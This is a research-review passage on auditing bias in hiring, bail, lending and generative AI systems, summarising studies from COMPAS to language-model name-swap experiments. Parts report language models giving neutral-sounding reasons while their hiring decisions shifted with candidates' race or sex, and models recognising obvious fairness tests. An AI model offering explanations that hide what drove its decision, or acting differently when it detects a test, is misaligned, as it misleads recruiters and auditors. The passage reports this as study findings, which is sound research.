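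The record also depends on the habits of a few contributors. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that such data typically reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur.

### Why counting cases does not give a rate

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This 55% rise may reflect more complete reporting, more use of AI, or greater risk in each use, so it does not show that AI systems became more harmful.

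Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because a country with more discrimination can have fewer known cases if auditors there find a smaller share of them. Suppose two countries each use 200 hiring tools. In the first, 20 tools discriminate and auditors find half of those, so the public learns of ten cases. In the second, 60 discriminate but auditors find only one in 20, so the public learns of three.

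The entries also differ in scale. Amazon's abandoned tool and pymetrics each count as one case, though pymetrics' models scored more than four million applications. One product can also produce many entries, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) points out about incidents involving children.

Nobody knows how many predictive systems are in use, and auditors do not choose which ones to test at random. They often start with systems they already suspect of discriminating, which would make discrimination seem more common than it is. But employers can withhold audits that find discrimination, and many systems are never audited, which would make it seem less common. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

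To calculate a rate, researchers need a defined set of systems or decisions and must apply the same test to each. The pymetrics study did this for one vendor, but nobody has done it for hiring tools in general. The known cases are better evidence of what problems can occur, and how, than of how common they are.

### Five baselines for one hiring tool

A measured disparity also needs a baseline. Suppose a new hiring tool recommends 30% of men and 25% of women, an impact ratio of 0.83. With the same 30% rate for men, the recruiters it replaced selected 21% of women, the employer's previous model selected 27%, and an equally accurate model that the employer could have used would have selected 28.5%.

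| Baseline | Impact ratio | Verdict on the new tool (0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| No disparity | 1.00 | Worse |
| Legal threshold (four-fifths rule) | 0.80 | Passes |
| Human recruiters | 0.70 | Better |
| Previous model | 0.90 | Worse |
| Best available alternative | 0.95 | Worse |

A rejected applicant could rightly complain that a fairer tool was available, even though the vendor's tool reduced the gap between men and women.

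The right baseline depends on the decision. An employer deciding whether to replace its recruiters with a model needs to compare the model with the recruiters, while an employer updating its software needs to compare the new model with the previous one. At the last step of a disparate impact claim, a court asks whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

The human baseline is the hardest to measure. Correspondence experiments show that some employers discriminate, but they don't show how a particular firm's recruiters compare with a particular tool. To make that comparison, researchers need ratings of the same people from both the recruiters and the tool.

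### Judges and an algorithm in New York

Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied these decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. They used 554,689 cases from 2008 to 2013, four fifths for training and the rest for testing.

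The judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. They also released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

The comparison is incomplete because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The outcome is on record for anyone the judge released, but if the model would release someone the judge jailed, the researchers have to estimate it from similar defendants who were released. That estimate could be too optimistic. In an example from the paper, judges might see gang tattoos that the data leave out and never release anyone who has one, so the released defendants would be safer than jailed ones with identical records.

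The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing judges. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. If judges ranked defendants correctly by risk, a stricter judge would jail everyone a lenient judge would, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge released. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth did. All of these additional people could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of them did.

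In a simulation, jailing people in order of predicted risk either reduced missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by about 42% without more missed court dates. These gains shrank to roughly 14% and 19% when the researchers assumed the worst case, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear.

The results on race are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. When the model jailed as many people as the judges did, the share from ethnic minorities rose slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%. The researchers could reduce this share and still beat the judges, but only by limiting how many Black and Hispanic defendants the model jailed, which would require a court to treat people differently by race. Using the model to jail fewer people would avoid this, and minorities would probably benefit most because they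 made up most of those jailed.

The judges' mistakes came partly from inconsistency. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges. Whatever made a judge depart from the usual pattern, such as a defendant's manner in court, seems to have misled more often than it helped. In bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple formulas could reproduce most decisions, but that judges sometimes treated similar defendants very differently. In a later analysis of New York City, reported by Courthouse News, Ashesh Rambachan concluded more cautiously that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk.

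New York's judges already had recommendations from a six-item checklist, so the study did not measure unaided human judgement. It also did not test what would happen if judges received the model's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that people often override algorithms. An override can add useful information or bring back a bias, so the fairest comparison is often between a judge with the tool and the same judge without it.

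### Volunteers against COMPAS

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found no such advantage for an algorithm. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants from the Broward County data. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and previous offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

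Predictions pooled from several people's answers about each defendant were 67% accurate, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). This was not significantly different from COMPAS's 65.2%. Individual participants averaged 62%. Even participants who did not know a defendant's race wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

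The experiment made prediction easier than it is for a judge, who may wait months to learn whether a decision was right and has to pick out the useful facts from a much longer file. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the test with 645 participants and four datasets. They got nearly the same result under the original conditions, with participants 64% accurate and COMPAS 65%.

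People did worse than the algorithms on the other three datasets. For violent crime, where only 11% of defendants were arrested again, COMPAS was 89% accurate, the same as predicting that nobody would be arrested again. Participants were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% without it, because they overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them how rare rearrest was.

A ranking test is more informative here. In one dataset, participants saw ten additional facts about each person, such as employment and drug use, and got no feedback. The half they considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned to prison, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 74% for an existing risk tool and 80% for the researchers' own model.

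Neither experiment tested judges. Together they suggest that a simple algorithm has little advantage over people when a few facts contain most of the useful information, and a larger one when people have to weigh many facts without learning from their mistakes. Where the outcome was a new arrest, both humans and algorithms were measured against an imperfect label.

### Recruiters and two CV-screening models

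Two algorithms can differ more from each other than either does from people. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 company for posts in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their CVs. The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then compared the models' choices with the recruiters' from January 2018 to April 2019.

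The standard model chose the applicants most likely to get and accept a job offer if interviewed. The exploring model also favored applicants whose chances were more uncertain. Suppose both models estimate a 10% chance for each of two applicants, but the company has interviewed thousands of people like the first and very few like the second. The plausible range might be 9% to 11% for the first and 2% to 18% for the second. The exploring model ranks people by the top of the range, so it picks the second. The result of that interview improves later predictions about similar people.

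| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of people selected for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models selected applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters selected, and both selected more women. But compared with the recruiters, the standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, while the exploring model more than doubled it. A version of the exploring model that was not given race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

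The choice of baseline matters here too. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants in the test period. Their impact ratio, compared with all other applicants, works out at about 0.69 for the recruiters and 0.29 for the standard model. The exploring model selects the other applicants at the lower rate, with a ratio of about 0.47. All three would fail the four-fifths rule. An employer that compared the exploring model only with its recruiters would see more diversity and better candidates, and might miss the legal risk.

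The researchers had no interview results for applicants whom recruiters had rejected, so they inferred them from similar applicants who did get interviews. The estimated hiring rates therefore have the same weakness as the bail study. The inference is more plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw largely the same information that the models used. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants whom strict recruiters selected did no better at interview than those whom lenient recruiters selected. If recruiters had noticed something useful that the data left out, the strict ones should have chosen better candidates.

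Being hired is also an imperfect label for being good at the job, since it depends on the interviewers' preferences. The company had performance ratings for only a few of the people it hired, and those ratings gave weak support to the models.

### Whether algorithms are easier to correct

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An auditor can run a model twice on the same application, changing only the applicant's sex, and see exactly how the output changes. This test is harder to run on a recruiter, who would remember the first CV and may not know why they rejected it. Algorithms can also expose human mistakes. Comparing judges' decisions with the bail model's predictions showed that judges gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's record.

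A known fault in a model can be quick to correct, as the experiment with new labels for the hospital algorithm showed, but bias in people is harder to change. Li and colleagues note that exercises to reduce bias have worked in laboratories, but there is less evidence that they work in real organisations.

The first objection is that a faulty model makes the same mistake about every similar applicant, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants they review, and another recruiter may judge the same people differently. If many employers buy from one vendor, all of them may reject the same applicant. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 60% of Fortune 100 companies worked with a single hiring company, HireVue. They did not necessarily all use the same model, but pymetrics showed that even separate models can share an input, such as one person's game results. Human prejudice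 can also be widespread, so the comparison depends on how often different recruiters make mistakes about the same applicants.

The second objection is that only people with access to a model can easily inspect it. Workday has kept its bias tests from the people suing it, and Rotterdam withheld the labels needed to check its welfare model. Rejected applicants may know even less about a secret model than about an interviewer they have met.

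Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee a correction, because someone has to want it fixed. A vendor can fix a shared model for all its clients at once, which nobody can do for thousands of recruiters. But British police forces got a fix to their face searches overturned.

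## Language models tested on the same decisions

An employer or lender can now score applicants automatically without training its own model. It can send each applicant's details as text to a large language model and ask for a rating. A few researchers have run language models and purpose-built models on the same cases. Many more have tested language models alone, usually by changing the name on an application.

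### Predictions from tables

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared traditional machine learning with language models on three public datasets. The first contains the COMPAS records from Broward County. The second, Adult, contains census records and whether each person earned more than $50,000. The third covers 30,000 credit card customers and whether they defaulted. The researchers examined two protected traits in each dataset, for a total of six tasks.

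The researchers trained four standard types of traditional model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and applied eight methods of reducing bias. Some of these methods alter the training data, for instance by removing the part of each feature that correlates with sex or race. One trains the model alongside a second model that predicts the protected trait from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first model when the second is accurate. Another changes only the predictions closest to the decision threshold.

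The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. It received each record as a list of facts, along with 16 solved examples from the training data. The eight methods used with language models change only those examples. For instance, half of the examples might come from the disadvantaged group, or all of them might be members of that group who had the favourable outcome. One method deliberately gives some examples the wrong label.

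The researchers measured bias in three ways. The first, the selection gap, is the difference between two groups' shares of favourable predictions. The second is the gap in true positive rates, the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model correctly identified. The third averages that gap with the gap in false positive rates. Across six tasks, the traditional methods had the smaller average gap in all 18 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. They also predicted better, significantly so in 20 of 24 comparisons.

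The table gives the selection gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Traditional, uncorrected | GPT-4o-mini, uncorrected | Traditional, average of eight methods | GPT-4o-mini, average of eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 18.1 | 26.2 | 10.8 | 15.4 |
| Adult, race | 9.8 | 21.3 | 6.0 | 10.6 |
| COMPAS, sex | 28.4 | 23.6 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 28.7 | 60.8 | 11.6 | 38.9 |
| Credit, sex | 2.1 | 8.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
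| Credit, age | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 6.8 |

With the bias-reduction methods, the traditional models' selection gaps were 48% smaller on average. Much of that comes from one task, COMPAS with race, and without it the figure would be about 31%. In that task the uncorrected models were almost equally accurate, at 65% for the traditional ones and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini's racial gap was more than twice as large.

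The averages also include methods that no lender would choose. On the Adult race task, the wrong-label method cut the accuracy of the newer GPT-5 to 54%. With no examples, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, nearly as often as an uncorrected traditional model (85%), but its selection gap was larger (16 points against 10). The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking only on the Adult dataset, where the traditional methods did significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons.

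Access to data explains much of the remaining difference. The traditional models learned from thousands of records, while the language model was given 16. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two language models, GPT-4o-mini and the small Qwen2.5-7B, by continuing their training on the full set of records. The fine-tuned models had smaller average gaps than the traditional methods in 11 of the 18 comparisons, though never significantly smaller. They predicted significantly better in nine of 24 comparisons. Fine-tuning cost about $8 and took about an hour for each task and method. The study is good evidence against prompting a language model when a lender has plenty of its own records, but much weaker evidence that language models are inherently more biased.

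All three datasets have been public for years, so the language models' training data may include them. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that this would help the language models, which still did worse. Their argument is persuasive for accuracy but less certain for bias, because a model trained on years of articles about race and COMPAS may also have learned to connect the two.

Earlier papers had reported better results for language models, partly because they used balanced test samples, with equal numbers from each group and with each outcome. When the researchers switched from a balanced sample of the Adult data to a random one, the language models' average selection gap more than doubled. In a balanced sample, men and women are equally likely to earn over $50,000, so accurate predictions produce no gap. Men are more likely to earn that much in the real data, so even a perfect predictor would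 have a selection gap, and the smallest gap in the table isn't necessarily the fairest result.

### A hiring vendor's comparison

Eightfold sells software that rates how well applicants fit a job. Four of its employees compared its Match Score model with nine general language models in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025). The company had a commercial interest in the result.

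The researchers used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. A candidate counted as successful after reaching a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Software removed names and contact details from every CV before any model processed it. The researchers treated a score at or above each model's median as a selection.

| Model | AUC | Lowest impact ratio by race | Lowest impact ratio by race and gender combined |
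|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

This study, too, compared a model trained for the task with models that were not. Match Score was trained on hiring records, whereas the language models received only a prompt, the CV and the job description. Match Score is also a live product, and if recruiters saw its ratings before they chose whom to interview, those ratings partly shaped the outcomes, which would inflate its measured accuracy.

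GPT-4o's lowest impact ratio by race was for Native American applicants, but the margin of error was 0.07, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. The ratio was 0.86 for Black applicants and 0.90 for white applicants, both measured against Asian applicants. The median is a generous cut-off because many applicants can share the median score. GPT-4o "selected" 68% of applicants and Llama 4 Maverick about 54%. Ratios tend to move towards 1 as a model selects more people, so an employer that interviews one applicant in 20 could see quite different ratios.

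The study also pooled candidates across jobs and industries, which can create disparities that exist in no single job. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the disparities to bias in the language models, but their figures could also reflect differences in which jobs each group applied for.

### Changing the name on a CV

Eightfold's test did not give the models applicants' names. Most other researchers have tested models by changing only the name. These correspondence experiments are much cheaper to run with a language model than with employers.

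The early results conflicted. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), An, Acquaye and colleagues asked models to write an email telling a named job applicant the result of their application. The models accepted applicants with white men's names most often and those with Hispanic men's names least often, though the order changed with the wording of the request.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found the opposite tendency. They used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 801 people who had supplied a CV and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, changing names and pronouns to suggest different races and sexes. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated each version from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately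 higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. The pattern held for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job advert. They made versions of each CV with names from different groups, pooled them, and checked whether every group appeared equally often near the top of the ranking. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, applied this test to four newer embedding models. All four selected groups unevenly, but not all favoured the same group. With Cohere's model, white women led most often, in 48% of cases. With Mistral's model, white men led in 73%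 of cases and white women in only 5%.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested the widest range of models. It used about 6,000 real US job adverts and asked each of 14 models whether to give an invented applicant a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name, and 13 of the models also judged pairs of men and women. The table shows results for seven of the models. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours white or male names.

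| Model | Release | Share of "yes" answers | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
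| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that developers' efforts to reduce discrimination first overshot and later came closer to neutral.

The evidence for a reversal is thin because it includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, which had rated women and minority applicants more highly in the Texas experiment. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024, so an update or the change of task may explain the difference.

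### Adding details about the employer

Companies can tell a language model to ignore race and sex, and in simple tests this usually works. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether it still works when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested.

Researchers gave language models real CVs from the information technology sector, with names that suggested race and sex, and included an instruction against bias in every prompt. In the simple version of the test, gaps in interview rates stayed close to zero. The researchers then added the name of a real company, such as Meta, with its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, and gaps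 of 6 to 9 points appeared for Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases don't seem to explain the direction of the gaps. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, and gave neutral-sounding reasons every time. A recruiter reading these explanations would therefore not notice the bias.

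Karvonen and Marks had more success altering the model's internal representation of a CV, which consists of long lists of numbers. They compared the average lists for white and Black applicants, and for men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. As the model read a new CV, they moved its numbers to the midpoint along those directions. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in four open models. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about one point or less in three of the models and by nearly four in the other. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor or ordinary customer of a closed model does not have.

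### Models from 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested two models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B, and three closed models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 12 invented applications each for jobs, credit and urgent medical care, and tested each application under 40 different names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked applications four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale than those with white names, a difference that was not significant after correction.

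A test may find no gap because it is too weak to detect one, so the researchers checked theirs by adding artificial gaps to the medical rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. With extra data on hiring, they ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four, but they could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or medical care.

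The yes-or-no test could reliably detect a hiring gap of about half a percentage point or more, averaged across the five models. Gao and colleagues had found a gap of about one point for Qwen3.5-397B. A gap of that size in only one of the five models would add 0.2 points to the average, too little for the test to detect reliably, so the two results are compatible.

Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts with no details about the employer, and mostly turned off the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts. Nobody has shown that the models of 2026 would stay neutral with the longer prompts a real company might write.

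### Mortgage decisions

Evidence on lending is scarcer. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a test of Google's Gemma-3-12B on mortgage applications with typically Black or white names. The researchers varied the credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and location, and used a regression to check whether the name affected approval. The name made no meaningful difference to approval rates or the model's confidence. The paper nevertheless reports bias in the model's internal workings.

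An earlier version of the same model, not yet trained to follow instructions, approved every application regardless of credit risk. No lender could use that version, although it would also have passed a name test.

Other signals may matter more than the names associated with Black and white people that most researchers use. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a mortgage loan officer's tasks and found systematic bias in how the models judged foreignness from non-English names. Several of these researchers work for Tidalwave, a company in the mortgage business.

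### Why the studies disagree

Results differ partly because models differ, as the two embedding models with opposite preferences show. But the same model can also give different results when the question changes. Employees of Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a woman's or an Arabic man's name changed the average score by no more than 0.002 on a ten-point scale, while too little experience lowered it by 2.25 points. When the model ranked the same kinds of profile side by side, demographic traits had a larger effect.

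An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In the Malt experiment, the model penalised a lack of experience slightly less for men with Arabic names, but a lack of reputation on the platform slightly more. Both differences were about 0.07 points, so they would rarely decide who gets a project. But a study of mostly inexperienced freelancers could find a difference in the opposite direction from a study of mostly newcomers to the platform.

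Studies also differ in how they signal race. Some use names, which only suggest it, while *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) stated the mortgage applicant's race in the prompt. Developers may have trained models to be careful when race is stated but not when a name, a college or a style of writing suggests it.

Some apparent bias is a general sensitivity to changes in the input. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the race or sex suggested by a name pushed a CV out of the top five for a job nearly half the time, but replacing a name with another from the same group had a similar effect. With Mistral's embedding model, replacing line breaks with spaces displaced 73% of the top five CVs. Researchers who only swap names between groups could mistake this sensitivity for discrimination. Order also affected rankings in Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, where the first of four candidates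 gained 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect they measured for race or sex.

Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four applications that differed only in names associated with different races, the models ranked them equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. That figure fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. But the models also ranked applications equally when they differed only in a hobby, so the equal rankings may reflect the otherwise identical content.

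Even a careful experiment can produce a false gap between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally matched Black names with weaker applications in one of their extra tests. Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared people with the same application.

### From a score gap to a selection rate

An average gap in scores does not show who would get an interview. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 4 out of 5. If a model gives one in 20 Black applicants an extra point, the group's average rises by 0.05 whether their scores go from 3 to 4 or from 4 to 5, but only applicants who go from 3 to 4 gain an interview.

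When Gaebler and colleagues applied GPT-3.5's ratings to the real teaching applicants, the cut-off determined which group was selected more often. The model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones with a cut-off of 5, white applicants more often with a cut-off of 4, and all three groups at nearly equal rates with a cut-off of 3. The sample was too small to measure the differences at the highest cut-off precisely.

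A gap in "yes" answers is closer to a gap in selection rates, but its importance depends on how many people the model accepts. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" for about 92% of white names and 90% of Black names, an impact ratio of 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku answered "yes" for about 28% of women and 22% of men. The gap is less than six percentage points, but the impact ratio is 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

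Both ratios describe invented pairs of applicants with equal qualifications. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teaching applications, GPT-3.5's impact ratios hardly changed, but a simple model could still infer many applicants' race and sex from what remained. Eightfold's test also gave the language models no names, and all nine had an impact ratio below four-fifths for at least one combination of race and gender.

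## Generative outputs that the older tests do not cover

When a language model ranks CVs or assesses loan applications, an auditor can compare selection rates as they would for any other scoring system. Auditing a model that writes a letter or draws a picture is harder because the older tests rely on assumptions that may not hold.

A selection rate requires a decision and a pool of applicants, and a request for a bedtime story involves neither. An error rate requires a correct answer, which a reference letter doesn't have. Even a simple name swap is harder to interpret. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling, so the same request can produce a different text each time. Two letters for Emily may therefore differ as much as a letter for Emily and one for Lakisha.

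*Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) contrasts generative systems with regression and classification models, which discriminate by giving people different scores or outcomes. Generative systems can also discriminate through the tone, content and context of their output.

### Lost opportunities and skewed portrayals

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, use a distinction between two kinds of harm that the researcher Kate Crawford drew in a 2017 lecture. An allocational harm occurs when a group unfairly loses resources or opportunities, such as jobs or loans. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes or misrepresents a group, whether or not anyone loses an opportunity.

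Some harms of representation are obvious from a single output. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abusive remarks in less than a day. Other harms only show up when many outputs are counted. If an image generator draws a man when asked for a doctor, nothing is wrong with that picture. Even seven men in ten pictures could be due to chance, since a generator equally likely to draw a man or a woman would draw at least seven men in 17% of such batches. But it would draw at least 70 men in 100 pictures less than once in 10,000 batches.

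Judging a generator's output requires a standard for how often each group should appear. Hacker and colleagues note that the standard for women in a job could be their actual share or an equal split. If 40% of doctors are women, a generator that draws women 40% of the time meets only the first standard. Some results meet neither standard. In 2023 the Washington Post prompted Stable Diffusion XL for photos of a person receiving social services, and it produced only non-white people, although 63% of Americans who received food stamps were white. Correcting a skew can also produce inaccurate images, as when Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers in 2024.

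An image generator could show different groups equally often and still portray them in a skewed way. Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Generative AI*, studied pictures of people in various occupations made by Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. All three generators showed bias against women and African Americans. They also tended to draw women as younger and smiling, and men as older, with neutral or angry expressions.

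These harms are difficult to challenge in court. According to Hacker and colleagues, many EU rules on discrimination concern the allocation of resources, so a claimant would have to show that the pictures led to unequal opportunities.

### Four case studies

Generated text can also cause allocative harm if someone uses it to make a decision. In the first of four case studies in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) imagined an employer that uses a language model to summarise CVs for a hiring manager. They generated 250 CVs for a social worker's job and made four versions of each, one each with a typically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name. Five small language models wrote the summaries.

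The researchers scored the five models' summaries with ROUGE, a common measure that counts how many words a summary shares with a reference version. Each model's average scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups, and Llama-2-7B scored highest. When another language model played the hiring manager and read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it selected white candidates for interview at a rate about 5% higher than that for Black or Hispanic candidates. With summaries from Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap between groups was under 2%. An employer relying on ROUGE might therefore have judged all five models fair and chosen Llama-2-7B, despite its larger gap in interview selection.

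To find the source of the bias, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarise the CVs without names and added the names afterwards. The simulated manager was then significantly less biased, so most of the bias probably came from the summaries. Measures designed for the task, such as how positive a summary was and whether it mentioned signs of reliability, would have favoured Gemma-2-2B. One pair of summaries by Qwen-2 illustrates the problem with ROUGE. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored higher than the one for "John Harris", but it was 27% shorter, and the manager interviewed only Harris.

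The second case study concerned red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful output. Developers often use a language model to write the provocations because human testers are expensive. Zollo and colleagues had seven models write 1,000 hostile questions each, made the questions about women, and counted how often four chatbots gave toxic answers. Llama3-8B appeared to be the worst of the four chatbots on all seven sets combined, but the best on the set written by Mistral-7B. A developer that tested only with Mistral-7B's questions could therefore have released Llama3-8B in the mistaken belief that it was the fairest of the four.

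The third study tested whether results from a single message carry over to a conversation. The researchers put hostile questions about gay people to chatbots, either on their own or after one, three or five ordinary exchanges about maths or health. Gemma-2-9B seemed less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the hostile question came first, but consistently more discriminatory in the longer conversations.

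In the fourth, the researchers varied the guidance scale, a setting that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 can adjust. Lower values produce more novel images. The researchers asked for pictures of white, Asian, Latina and Black women and used software to rate how sexual each picture was. At a setting of 3, the ratings were similar for all four groups. From 7 upwards, they were far higher for Latina women than for the others, so a developer that tested only the low setting would have missed the difference.

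Zollo and colleagues present these studies as illustrations. They compared small language models, and only the first study included a decision based on the output, which a simulated manager made. The studies therefore show that a test's result can reverse when its conditions change, but not how often this happens.

Karvonen and Marks later found a similar sensitivity in larger models when they added details about the employer, though they tested hiring decisions rather than free text.

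### Bias question sets

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published their models' scores on sets of questions that test for bias in model reports. The best-known set is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes it as 58,492 questions on nine social dimensions, such as age and race, and two combinations of them. For each question, a model chooses a stereotyped answer, an answer that goes against the stereotype, or "unknown".

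In this invented example, a model reads that a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old came to a computer class, and it must say who needed help. The correct answer is "unknown", because the text doesn't include that information. Another version adds that the 25-year-old had never used a computer, to test whether the model will give a correct answer that goes against the stereotype.

For the ambiguous questions, the bias score multiplies how often the model guesses by how far its guesses lean towards the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 80 of the other 100. The lean is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Multiplying by the 10% of questions on which the model guessed gives 0.06, or 6 on a scale from −100 to 100. A second model that guesses 20 times, but follows the stereotype every time, scores 2. A model can therefore improve its score by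 declining to guess, which is sensible for these questions, but the score is little evidence of what the model does when it has to write something.

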